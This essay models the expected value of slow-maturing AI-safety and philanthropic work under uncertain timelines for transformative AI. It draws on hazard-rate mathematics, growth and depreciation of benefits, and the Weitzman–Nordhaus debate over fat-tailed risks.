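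Suppose that the experts pass these tests, and that one estimates a hazard of 20% a year and the other 2%. Averaging their survival probabilities gives the same S(30) of 28% as before, nearly all of it from the slower forecaster. Cutting the slower forecaster's weight from one half to one tenth reduces S(30) to 6%, and 96% of that still comes from the slower forecaster. Changing the weight therefore changes the height of the tail, but the tail keeps the shape of the slowest forecast.

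Another way to pool the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of the two probability densities and rescale it to total 1. With exponential forecasts, this gives the curve for the average rate, 11%, so S(30) is 4%. Under this method, the faster forecaster can nearly veto late dates. Averaging suits cases where one expert's picture is right and nobody knows whose. The geometric mean makes more sense when each expert has different evidence about the same picture, because one person's strong evidence against a late date should then count for everyone. Ord's reason for pooling, that the other expert may see more clearly, supports averaging. But someone who thinks the experts disagree because they have different evidence could accept his premise about peers, use the geometric mean, and get a much shorter tail.

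### What could make AI late

The most direct reason for the spread of rates is that AI research may lack some essential ideas. *Views on when AGI comes* argues that AGI will come from combining significant insights, many of which depend on earlier ones. Adding researchers barely speeds up such a sequence. The essay suggests modelling the wait with a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the total time for a fixed number of successive stages of random length.

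Suppose each missing idea takes ten years on average, and that one, three or six ideas are missing, with equal probability. The chance of waiting more than thirty years is 46%, and the chance of waiting more than sixty is 17%. The six-idea case accounts for 87% of the chance of waiting more than sixty years. Each case on its own has a thin tail, so the long tail comes mostly from not knowing how many ideas are missing. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling up was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. This supports the view that something is missing, but those experts could still expect someone to find it soon.

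Growth in computing power may also slow. Ord told Wiblin that much of the recent growth came from companies spending more money and from chip factories switching production from phones to AI. Neither can continue for long, and new factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. He expects growth to slow around 2030. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. A millionfold increase takes ten years if the amount used for training quadruples every year, and 34 years if it grows by half every year. But this kind of error is only loosely related to useful ability, and Ord acknowledges that the newer method of training models on problems with checkable answers brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

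Governments could also choose to delay AI. Ord thinks a treaty or moratorium alone creates at least a 10% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2040. Because his median is 2038, that is at least a fifth of the probability he gives to dates after 2040. He distinguishes a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it, from a pause, after which development resumes by default. Wiblin records his view that a long moratorium could come to seem normal and grow easier to maintain. It could also let computing power build up while developers cluster just below the limit, and the hazard rate would then jump when the moratorium ended.

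The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence for delays on that scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned run, which ended on August 28. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. These events show that a leading company will stop some work when its safeguards fail. But one company stopping for weeks has little effect on the chance that AI takes thirty years, unless the pause makes a binding agreement more likely.

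A war could delay AI by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan, and a collapse of civilisation could delay it for much longer. Wiblin complains that forecasters who assign some probability to late dates rarely explain whether it reflects events like these or technical difficulty. The distinction matters to the funder because a thirty-year project may not survive a collapse that delays AI long enough for the project to finish.

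AI might also never arrive. Davidson's report considers giving some probability to AGI being impossible, which would keep the survival curve from ever falling below that probability. With a 5% chance that AI never comes and a 10% yearly hazard otherwise, S(30) is 10%, and just over half of that is the chance that AI never comes. Work that reduces the danger from transformative AI has no benefit if such AI never arrives, so the funder should subtract this part before valuing the thirty-year project. That leaves a 5% chance that the project is both ready and needed.

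### The case for a thinner tail

All the curves so far assumed that the hazard stays constant under each hypothesis, or rises only as researchers find a fixed number of missing ideas. If AI capabilities improve rapidly every year, the hazard might rise every year too. *Views on when AGI comes* discusses Carl Shulman's argument that researchers are now moving through possible levels of computing power much faster than in most of AI's history, so the chance of reaching the required level in any given year is unusually high. The essay replies that this argument works only if every necessary input is growing as quickly, and that the number of original thinkers is not.

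If Shulman is right, uncertainty about the hazard rate may not produce a fat tail. In the gamma example, S(30) was 17%. If every possible hazard rate instead grows exponentially, doubling every five years, S(30) falls to 0.5%. The averaged hazard then climbs to about 21% a year and stays there instead of declining towards zero, so the tail is thin. A hazard that rises only linearly would still leave a power-law tail.

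AI that contributes to AI research could produce growth of that kind. 80,000 Hours reports Davidson's view that once AI significantly accelerates research, it is hard to imagine AGI taking another 17 years. Wiblin has a similar intuition about the 2040s. He says that even on conservative projections, the industry would have 10,000 times as much computing power by 2040, far more researchers and the results of many more experiments.

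In the interview published in August 2026, Ord accepted that AI research might accelerate explosively but thought it unlikely. AI had mostly taken over programming and simple experiments. He suspected that even instantaneous programming might not change timelines much, because researchers would still have to decide what to try. Even if AI could replace every human skill involved, progress might level off as the systems grew more complex. He also doubted that success in mathematics and programming would carry over to work without checkable answers. For example, an AI that learned to run a café by the same method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even a superintelligent system might begin as a brilliant entry-level employee and need six months to twenty years to reach senior competence, depending on the job. Wiblin answered that many copies could pool their experience, or learn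 from simulations.

Several of these replies describe the limits of AI systems in mid-2026, and newer systems could soon prove them wrong. Ord's point about benchmarks is harder to refute. Researchers can often predict when AI will master a given test, but they don't know how many more tests lie between that one and transformative AI. Even if the trend in METR's time horizons continued perfectly, nobody knows what length of task would be enough for transformative AI.

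A forecaster can accept most of the case for fast progress and still have a long tail. For example, a forecaster who gives 80% credence to the fast hypothesis, with its doubling hazards, and 20% to a constant hazard of 2% a year has an S(30) of 11%, almost all of it from the slow hypothesis. Bringing S(30) below 2% would require cutting credence in the slow hypothesis to less than 3%. Ord also told Wiblin that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, that will suggest something more is needed. For the forecaster in this example, ten years without arrival would raise credence in the slow hypothesis from 20% to 46%.

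## How slow work gains and loses value before AI arrives

The thirty-year project in the earlier examples delivers its whole benefit at once and keeps it for ever. Most real work doesn't do this. A movement grows gradually, research goes out of date, and an organisation can collapse before it has achieved anything. To value such work, a funder has to estimate its payoff profile, b(t), the benefit the work will have produced if transformative AI arrives t years from now. The expected value is the average of b(t) over the timeline distribution.

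### Four payoff shapes

The simplest profile is a step. The benefit is zero until the lag, L, has passed, and then stays at a fixed amount, B:

b(t) = 0 if t < L, and B if t ≥ L

A book's benefit over time is close to a step. In Forethought, Ord explains that his five-year lag covers planning the book, winning a contract, writing it and waiting for publication, plus at least another year before the book has much effect. A treaty's benefit is also a step, because the treaty binds nobody until it comes into force, but no one knows beforehand how long the negotiations will take. That uncertainty turns the step into a slope when we calculate the expected benefit. If a treaty is worth 10 units and is equally likely to take any length of time from 5 to 25 years, its expected benefit is zero at year 5, 5 units at year 15, and 10 units from year 25 onwards.

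On a steady ramp, the benefit grows by the same amount, c, each year after the lag:

b(t) = c × (t − L) if t > L

A doctorate can have this profile. A student who graduates after five years and then produces half a unit of useful research a year will have contributed 2.5 units by year 10 and 7.5 by year 20.

Under compound growth, the yearly gain is proportional to what already exists. If the work starts at b₀ and grows at rate g, then

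b(t) = b₀ × e^(gt)

A movement can grow as its members recruit new members. A political career can also grow, but in jumps. Forethought points out that politicians can use state offices and junior national ones as stepping stones to more powerful positions, which makes supporting them more valuable if AI comes in 2035 or 2045 than if it comes in 2027.

Compound growth eventually runs out of recruits, money or problems that anyone knows how to solve. A common formula for growth that reaches a plateau is the logistic curve, with a ceiling K:

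b(t) = K / (1 + (K/b₀ − 1) × e^(−gt))

A research field might follow this curve, growing almost exponentially while it is small and then slowing until growth stops as it approaches the ceiling.

The four invented projects below all deliver 10 units if AI arrives in twenty years.

| Benefit if AI arrives after | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step with a ten-year lag | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
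| Ramp of half a unit a year | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Compound growth of 15% a year from 0.5 units | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10 | 202 |
| Growth of about 18% a year at first, with a ceiling of 20 units | 1.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 19.5 |

The last two projects are hard to tell apart for the first twenty years, but after forty years one is worth ten times as much as the other. So a funder who has watched a movement grow for twenty years may still not know which curve it is on.

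The size of the problem also limits how much value the work can have. If the chance of a catastrophe starts at 10%, the limit is 100 units, which the compounding project would reach after 35 years. Forethought expects the risk to be lower if AI comes later, which would reduce the limit further.

### Evidence on lags and growth

Ord illustrates compound growth with Giving What We Can, an organisation he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined, and he thinks the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Growing from two founders to 10,000 members in that time requires an average of 65% a year. But adding about 590 members every year would have produced the same total, so these two figures don't show whether the growth was compound.

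His other example is the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found when the two met about ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners. If it grew from one person to 300, it grew by an average of 77% a year. Another decade at that rate would bring it to 90,000 people, so past growth is a poor guide to the next ten years.

Larger groups have grown more slowly. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. It considers it plausible that a similar pace could continue for another 10 to 20 years. Over twenty years, growth of 10% a year multiplies a group's size by about 7, and growth of 25% a year multiplies it by about 87. The number of people working at technical AI safety organisations has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, to roughly 600 in 2025, although that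 count excludes many researchers in universities and elsewhere.

A movement's funds can grow quickly and disappear even faster. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, estimated that the effective altruism movement's funds had grown by 21% a year since 2015, from $10 billion to $32.3 billion. Of that total, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after the paper was published. Without his fortune, the growth rate would have been 6% or 7%.

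Fields of research and advocacy can take decades to produce results, even when they succeed. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes how 26 thinkers met in 1938 to revive free-market economics, and how their ideas came to dominate economic policy in the United States and Britain by about 1980. For most of that time, they developed their ideas while governments followed other schools. Then the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited the alternatives, and politicians adopted the group's programme within a few years. The benefit came mostly at once, after about forty years, and an outside event determined when. Muehlhauser also credits luck and the support of big business, which stood to gain from the policies.

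Bioethics moved faster and reached a plateau. Foundations spent an estimated $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and in 2008 all 59 schools in another survey did. Once every school teaches the subject, this part of the benefit can't grow.

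Science can also have long lags. Of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology by 1965, 15 went to people the Rockefeller Foundation had funded, on average about twenty years earlier. Prizes often come long after the discoveries they honour, so the lag to the first useful result was probably shorter.

All these examples are skewed towards success, because people remember and write about the projects that worked. Muehlhauser found some of his cases in collections of philanthropic successes, and he favoured fields whose history was well documented. He did include two fields that barely grew. Cryonics, which freezes people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, had attracted little funding since the mid-1980s. Advocates of both courted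 popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. But he allows that the two fields may have stayed small simply because their ideas were not feasible.

Funders who remember only the successful movements can greatly overestimate how fast the next one will grow. Suppose a funder starts ten movements of equal size. Nine soon collapse, and the tenth grows by 25% a year for twenty years. The tenth ends up 87 times its original size, but the average over all ten is only 8.7 times, which corresponds to growth of 11% a year.

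Some failures in AI safety are documented. According to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, AI Safety Support, a group that helped newcomers enter the field, had received $425,000 by July 2022, nearly half of it from the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. The group shut down in July 2023. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* blamed only a lack of funding and added that restarting such a group isn't easy, because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. Another reader asked about other factors. The online directory announced in *Map of AI Safety v2* includes a "graveyard" of discontinued projects. Calculating a failure rate from such a list would also require knowing when each project began and ended, and how many others began at the same time.

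### How the benefit shrinks

Research can lose its value when developers switch to a different kind of AI. In March 2026 Ord observed that nine years earlier, neither large language models nor transformers, the design they are built on, existed. The core technology could change as much again by 2035. Research on how one design works may then be of little use, while research on what makes any powerful system dangerous may stay useful for longer.

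Cook and Corlouer needed numbers for such losses in a model of how quickly funders should spend. Cook guessed the numbers and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. The guesses date from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| What shrinks | Yearly rate | Half-life | Half-lives within Cook's 90% range | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
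| Usefulness of safety research | 3% | 23 years | 3.5–69 years | 41% |
| Influence over AI development | 25% | 2.8 years | 3 months–4.6 years | 0.06% |
| Immediately useful work, such as safety measures on current systems | 50% | 1.4 years | – | practically zero |
| Chance that the work still matters after catastrophes and other outside events | 2% | 35 years | 14–139 years | 55% |

Cook estimated how fast research loses value by asking how much of the work on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. His guess of between 1% and 30% implies a loss of between 4% and 16% a year over those 28 years, but he divided by 38 years, which made the rates look lower. His 3% a year would leave 43% of the research useful in 2050. That is defensible for safety research as a whole but too generous for work on language models. Language models are still the leading kind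 of AI in 2026, but that is only weak evidence about 2050.

Influence fades much faster in this table because it depends on particular people and companies. An AI company whose staff listen to safety researchers can fall behind its rivals, and the number of companies can grow. Forethought notes that many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and would probably have less access if a government took over AI development or if China moved ahead. Ord adds that warnings from people in AI safety may lose credibility if many years pass without the changes they predicted. New influence may also cost more. Cook guessed that a given sum bought only 60% as much in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

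Fast depreciation can turn a ramp into a plateau. If new work adds c units a year and the existing stock shrinks at rate δ, then

b(t) = (c/δ) × (1 − e^(−δt))

which levels off at c/δ. Someone who gains one unit of influence a year and loses 25% of the stock a year never holds more than 4 units, however long AI takes. At the 3% rate for research, the ceiling is 33 units, and after thirty years the stock has reached about 20.

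Organisations can also fizzle out, lose their money or drift from their original values. Forethought suggests allowing for this by lowering the growth rate. If a movement grows by 25% a year and has a 5% yearly chance of collapse, its expected size grows by about 20% a year. This gives the right expected value but hides how uneven the outcomes are. After thirty years, there is a 78% chance that the movement has collapsed, and all the expected value comes from the 22% chance that it survives.

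Other people may do the same work later. A project's benefit is the difference it makes, so if it only brings a result forward, the benefit ends when the result would have appeared anyway. Suppose a project founds a field by year 8 and reduces the risk by 10 units, but others would have founded the same field by year 25. Then b(t) is 10 between years 8 and 25 and zero afterwards. On the invented forecast from the first section, the project has a 55% chance of being ready before AI arrives, so it would be worth 5.5 units if nobody else did the work. Because others would do it by year 25, only the 30% chance that AI arrives between years 8 and 25 counts, and the project is worth 3 units.

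Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness in their model is probably how it handles outside research, especially for people who expect AI to come late. They suggest raising the discount rate to cover the chance that someone else solves the problem, but admit that this treats the solution as a surprise. They also mention the alternative of treating a funder's research as speeding up progress that would happen anyway, as in the example above. It is usually hard to tell how large the speed-up was, even afterwards. Muehlhauser had the impression that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early philanthropic funders, but said it was hard to know for sure.

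Finally, a catastrophe unrelated to AI could make the work useless. This is the main reason for the 2% in the table, which Cook and Corlouer call a discount rate. It means that the work has a smaller chance of still mattering by 2100, not that preventing a disaster then matters less than preventing one today. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 2% rate leaves 21% of the value.

Cook's rate of 2% a year may be far too high for catastrophes alone. Two Forethought researchers each estimated the chance of avoiding non-AI-takeover catastrophes, such as wars and pandemics, over roughly the next century. They gave 97% and 98.5% if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, and 95% and 95.5% if that takes until 2045. The extra 18 years lower the chance by 2 to 3 percentage points, or less than 0.2% a year. At 2% a year, the drop would be 30%. Cook's rate is more than ten times higher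 than the researchers' estimates imply, though it also covers lesser disasters that would interrupt the work and risks nobody has thought of.

A collapse of civilisation could both delay AI and destroy a project, so a funder should not treat the delay and the loss as independent.

### Growth minus losses

When growth and losses all happen at constant rates, they combine by simple subtraction. Suppose a research field has produced 1 unit of benefit so far. It grows at rate g, its findings lose relevance at rate δ, and outside events make the work useless at rate d. With continuous rates, as in the previous section, the benefit after discounting is

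e^(gt) × e^(−δt) × e^(−dt) = e^((g − δ − d)t)

If growth is 10%, depreciation 8% and the discount rate 2%, the exponent is zero. The field keeps growing, but its discounted value is 1 unit whether AI arrives in ten years or sixty. The 8% depreciation rate is within the range that Cook's guesses imply for research on language models.

| Discounted benefit if AI arrives after | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |
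|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, no losses | 2.7 | 20 | 403 |
| 10% growth, 3% depreciation, 2% discount | 1.6 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 10% growth, 8% depreciation, 2% discount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% growth, 25% depreciation, 2% discount | 0.2 | 0.006 | practically zero |

The second row uses Cook's central guesses for research, and the last uses his guess for influence. All four rows have the same growth rate, so past growth alone does not show that slow work becomes more valuable with time.

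The depreciation rate must include only losses that the growth rate leaves out. A movement's membership growth is already net of members who leave, so subtracting them again would count that loss twice. Depreciation can still include members' knowledge going out of date, which membership growth doesn't measure.

Research output may also grow more slowly than the number of people or the amount of money in the field. Cook guessed that doubling the money spent on research in a year produces only 23% more new research. If so, when spending grows by 10% a year, yearly research output grows by only 3%. He could not decide whether existing research makes further research cheaper, so he set that effect to zero. Existing research can split a large problem into parts that many people can tackle at once, but it can also leave the field stuck on a few hard questions, with more for each newcomer to learn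 first.

### When the discount rate is uncertain

Cook gave a 90% range of 0.5% to 5% for the discount rate. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the true rate is constant but unknown, the effective rate falls with time.

The reason is the same as for an unknown hazard rate: the funder has to average the surviving fractions of value, not the rates. If the rate is either 0.5% or 5%, with equal probability, that average is

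A(t) = ½e^(−0.005t) + ½e^(−0.05t)

The effective rate in year t is the rate at which this average is shrinking at that time, −A′(t)/A(t).

| | Now | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value left if the rate is 0.5% | 100% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| Value left if the rate is 5% | 100% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Average value left | 100% | 78% | 54% | 31% |
| Effective yearly rate | 2.75% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.55% |
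| Value left at a constant 2.75% | 100% | 76% | 44% | 6% |

After a century, the effective rate has fallen almost to the lower of the two. In general, the effective rate is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times the value that would remain under it. It falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under those weights, so it keeps falling as long as any uncertainty remains.

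The discount factor here is the probability that the work still matters. Because the rate is unknown, that probability is the average of the probabilities under each possible rate. This avoids a problem economists have argued about when applying this result to interest rates, where averaging future values instead of present ones can give the opposite answer.

Depreciation works the same way. In Cook's two extremes for language-model research, 30% or 1% of the work is still useful in 2050. If the two are equally likely, the expected share is 15.5%, nearly all of it from the 30% case. Averaging the two depreciation rates first would give 5.5%.

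Uncertainty about the growth rate has an even stronger effect. Suppose net growth is either zero or 10% a year, with equal probability. The average benefit after thirty years is 10.5 times the starting value, compared with 4.5 times at a steady 5%. The further ahead a funder looks, the more the average depends on the most optimistic growth rate, and the more important it is to include a ceiling.

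The calculations above also assume that the unknown discount rate is independent of when AI arrives. If the rate is high because of wars that also delay AI, high rates will be more common in futures where AI arrives late than in futures overall. If the high rate applies in three quarters of the futures where AI takes a century, the work keeps an average of 16% of its value across those century-long futures, about half of the 31% in the table.

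## When late dates account for most of the expected value

The expected value of slow work is the average of its payoff profile, b(t), over the timeline distribution. If f(t) is the arrival density, meaning the probability per year that transformative AI arrives t years from now, then

expected value = ∫ f(t) b(t) dt

where the integral runs from today into the indefinite future. This counts a unit of benefit the same whenever AI arrives. It leaves out leverage, which the research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* treats separately from probability.

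### Counting value by year of work

A funder can also add up the value year by year as the work builds up. The survival probability falls as arrivals become possible, so f(t) = −S′(t). For work that starts with no benefit, b(0) = 0, integrating by parts from today to a distant date T gives

∫ f(t) b(t) dt = ∫ b′(t) S(t) dt − b(T) S(T)

The last term is the benefit at date T multiplied by the chance that AI is still to come. If it shrinks to zero as T grows, then

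expected value = ∫ b′(t) S(t) dt

Safety progress made in year t is useful only if AI has not arrived by then, which has probability S(t).

If AI is certain to arrive eventually, the last term shrinks to zero when the benefit has a ceiling, or when the benefit never falls and its expected value is finite. If AI might never arrive, the term does not shrink to zero, so the funder should first subtract the probability that AI never arrives from S(t).

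For a step, the whole gain comes at the lag, L, so the expected value is the benefit multiplied by the survival probability at that date:

expected value = B × S(L)

If other people would have done the same work by some later date, the benefit ends then, and the funder subtracts B times the survival probability at that date.

For a ramp that gains c units a year after the lag, the expected value is c times the area under the survival curve from L onwards. Suppose the student who graduates after five years then produces half a unit of research a year, in a career that ends in year 45. On the invented forecast from the first section, the area under the curve between years 5 and 45 is 12.4 years, so the expected value of the research is 6.2 units. About 75% of that value comes from the possible arrivals in years 40 and 80, which together have only a 25% probability.

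For compound growth from a starting size b₀, counting only what the growth adds, the expected value is

b₀ × g × ∫ e^(gt) S(t) dt

The term inside the integral rises when the growth rate exceeds the hazard rate and falls when the hazard rate is higher, so comparing the two rates is a quick way to judge whether late dates will matter much.

### Ord's book

Ord's book is a step with a lag of five years, and on his forecast S(5) is 80%. To match an alternative that took effect immediately, the book would have to be 1.25 times as good. This ratio, 1/S(L), is the break-even multiplier for a step with lag L.

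Ord's median is 12 years, so a project with a 12-year lag has a break-even multiplier of 2. For lags of five to ten years, the multiplier is between 1.25 and 2, which is fairly low. In Forethought, Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. His guess is lower than the multiplier alone would suggest because he also allows for the extra value of working on AI safety now, while few other people are working on it.

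The book's value doesn't depend on a long tail, because the book does as much good if AI arrives in year 6 as in year 60. A forecaster who was sure that AI would arrive between years 6 and 15 would value it more highly than Ord does.

### A compounding example

Late dates matter much more for work that compounds. Suppose a research community grows by 10% a year and its benefit, measured in multiples of its starting size, is

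b(t) = 1.1^t − 1

until year 30, when growth stops. From then on the benefit stays at 1.1^30 − 1, or 16.4.

Ord states four points on his distribution: 10% by year 3, 20% by year 5, 50% by year 12 and 90% by year 100. To fill in the gaps, spread the probability between neighbouring points evenly over the logarithm of time. The 40% between years 12 and 100 is then divided like this:

ln(30/12) / ln(100/12) = 0.916 / 2.120 = 43%

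So 43% of those 40 percentage points, or 17.3 points, fall between years 12 and 30. That puts 67.3% of the probability before year 30 and leaves 32.7% after it, compared with 29% under the smooth curve behind the earlier figure for Ord. Averaging the benefit within each period in the same way gives this table.

| AI arrives in years | Probability | Average benefit | Contribution | Share of value |
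|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1% |
| 5–12 | 30% | 1.2 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 12–20 | 9.6% | 3.6 | 0.34 | 5% |
| 20–30 | 7.6% | 9.9 | 0.76 | 11% |
| 30–100 | 22.7% | 16.4 | 3.74 | 54% |
| After 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.64 | 24% |

The total expected value is 6.9. Arrivals after year 30 have about a third of the probability but account for 78% of that value. On the same forecast, they account for 41% of the expected value of Ord's book.

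The same 6.9 can also be divided by the year in which the work is done. All the growth happens in the first thirty years, so work done after year 30 adds no value, and the decade from year 20 to year 30 supplies 55% of the total. A late arrival is valuable here because it leaves time for that decade of growth. The funder can benefit from it without knowing what happens in the year 2100, because the tail beyond year 30 affects the result only through its total probability, not its shape.

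The 78% depends on several assumptions. One is that the benefit grows in proportion to the community. Many kinds of work have diminishing returns, and a common assumption is that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of benefit. The benefit then follows the logarithm of resources, which turns 10% growth into a steady ramp. If that ramp also levels off in year 30, its value is proportional to the smaller of t and 30:

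- Arrivals before year 30 contribute 6.3.
- Arrivals after year 30 contribute 30 × 32.7%, or 9.8.

The later arrivals then still account for most of the value (61%), and the funder no longer needs to believe in compounding to reach that conclusion.

The assumption that the benefit lasts is more fragile. Suppose instead that the community stops growing in year 30 and its work then loses 5% of its value each year, roughly the combined rate of depreciation and outside disruption in Cook's central guesses. Arrivals after year 30 then contribute 1.4 of a total of 2.9, so their share drops to 48%. Anyone who argues that late dates account for most of the value of slow work has to explain why the work will still be useful decades after it stops growing.

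The date when growth stops matters even more. If the community kept growing by 10% a year until year 100, it would reach almost 14,000 times its starting size, and the expected value would rise from 6.9 to about 1,690. The 10% chance that AI takes more than a century would account for over four-fifths of that. No movement's track record could justify such a forecast, so the higher expected value mostly reflects the lack of an earlier limit on growth.

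### When the expected value is infinite

With no ceiling at all, the expected value may not be finite. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant h and the benefit grows from nothing as e^(gt) − 1. Then

expected value = ∫ g e^(gt) e^(−ht) dt = g ∫ e^(−(h − g)t) dt = g / (h − g)

if g is less than h. With a hazard of 5% and growth of 4%, the value is 4. At 4.9% growth it is 49. At 5% every future year adds the same amount, so the sum never stops growing, and above 5% each year adds more than the one before.

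Below that threshold, growth has the same effect on the weighting as a lower hazard. If the benefit, including the starting unit, is e^(gt), the product of the density and the benefit is h e^(−(h − g)t). With the same 5% hazard and 4% growth, this product shrinks at only 1% a year. Arrivals after year 30 then have 22% of the probability but account for 74% of the expected value, even though the distribution has a thin tail.

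Ordinary growth rates can exceed the threshold. An exponential forecast with Ord's median of 12 years has a hazard of 5.8% a year, and Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown well above that rate, by 10–25% a year. If that growth could continue forever, its expected value would be infinite even on this thin-tailed forecast.

When the hazard rate is constant but unknown, the expected value is infinite if growth exceeds the lowest possible rate. A forecaster who gives equal odds to rates of 20% and 2% has an average of 11%, but growth of 3% is enough to make the expected value infinite, because it is infinite at the 2% rate and that rate has a 50% chance of being the true one.

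Under a heavy tail there is no safe growth rate above zero. By definition, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. So for any growth rate g, however small, there is some date after which S(t) stays above e^(−gt). From then on

g e^(gt) S(t) > g

and adding up more than g every year for ever gives an infinite total. This holds for the lognormal as well as for the power law.

The proof doesn't establish how far away that date is. On the smooth lognormal curve through Ord's median and 90th percentile, the hazard rate falls below 1% about 108 years from now. If a benefit grows by 1% a year, each successive year adds less to the expected value until then, and more afterwards. The infinite expected value therefore comes entirely from dates more than a century away, where the curve is an unchecked extrapolation.

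Slower growth in the benefit is less likely to make the expected value infinite. If the benefit grows as t^m, where t is time, and the survival probability eventually falls as t^(-a), the expected value is finite only if m is less than a. With a lognormal tail, it is finite for any m. This is why the fund that bought one unit a year had a finite expected value on the lognormal curve and an infinite one on the power law with a = 1.

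### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued about a similar infinity in climate policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The extra unit is worth more if the future is poor. In his model its worth is C^(−η), where C is future consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. If Y is the logarithm of C, the expected worth is proportional to the average of

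e^(−ηY)

If Y follows a bell curve whose width is known, this average is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of Y. In a disaster, as Y becomes very negative, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, which is faster than the probability falls. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations there are. Weitzman called the general result the dismal theorem.

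Weitzman's mathematics closely matches the case of slow work. Falling log consumption corresponds to passing years, risk aversion corresponds to the growth rate, and uncertainty about a parameter lengthens the tail in both cases. Weitzman defines a fat tail by the same condition that makes the expected value of uncapped growth diverge, so his "fat" covers every heavy tail, including the lognormal.

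His model sets a floor under consumption, derived from the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. If that value is 100 times annual consumption and η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption is worth at most about 10,000 times what it is worth now. If the value is 1,000 times annual consumption, the maximum is about a million times. Under the theorem, the expected worth of the extra unit grows without limit as this value rises. He didn't conclude from this that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

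The economist William Nordhaus, whose models of climate policy Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found that the result needs special conditions, which don't hold in a wide range of cases. A longer draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), shows that in a simplified version of the model, the result requires both a fat tail and risk aversion that exceeds the tail's exponent by at least one. Nordhaus estimated that exponent from past collapses in national output and consumption, at between about 2.3 and 4.5. If the exponent is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. These collapses are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, though, because a ruined country can usually trade with others or receive aid.

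Nordhaus also objects to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. That view would imply that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it will hit. He considers this absurd because people accept very small risks of disaster when removing them would be extremely expensive.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first of these replies by conceding that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting losses or cutting off the distribution. But he objected that the finite answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set, and nobody has good evidence for that. He recommended presenting cost-benefit results under many different assumptions about extremes and admitting that the results may not agree. Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the published version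 of his critique, that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. Both thought that extreme outcomes deserved careful study, but they disagreed about how often those outcomes should overturn an ordinary calculation.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the debate and found most of the objections unconvincing. Some critics had pointed out that an infinite price for the first unit sent to the future only means that society should send some, and that the best amount is still less than everything. Millner agreed, but noted that this assumes a way to send consumption to the future with certainty, which climate policy can't offer. He extended the theorem to policies with uncertain effects. In his version, temperature has a probability density that falls as the power p, economic losses rise as the power γ, and the calculation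 converges only if

p > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If p and γ are both 2, risk aversion has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper loss curve, where γ is about 6.7, it has to be below 1.15. Millner thought the objection about infinitely bad ruin did survive. The standard welfare formula can't handle catastrophes, so economists have to decide explicitly how bad a catastrophe is.

### What changes when the benefit has a ceiling

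For work that reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, part of that decision is already made, because no project can lower the probability of a catastrophe below zero. Weitzman allows that his problem goes away when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, and the limit on a probability is that kind of knowledge.

It also restricts how much a long lag can be worth. If a project has no benefit before year L and can never deliver more than B, then

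expected value ≤ B × S(L)

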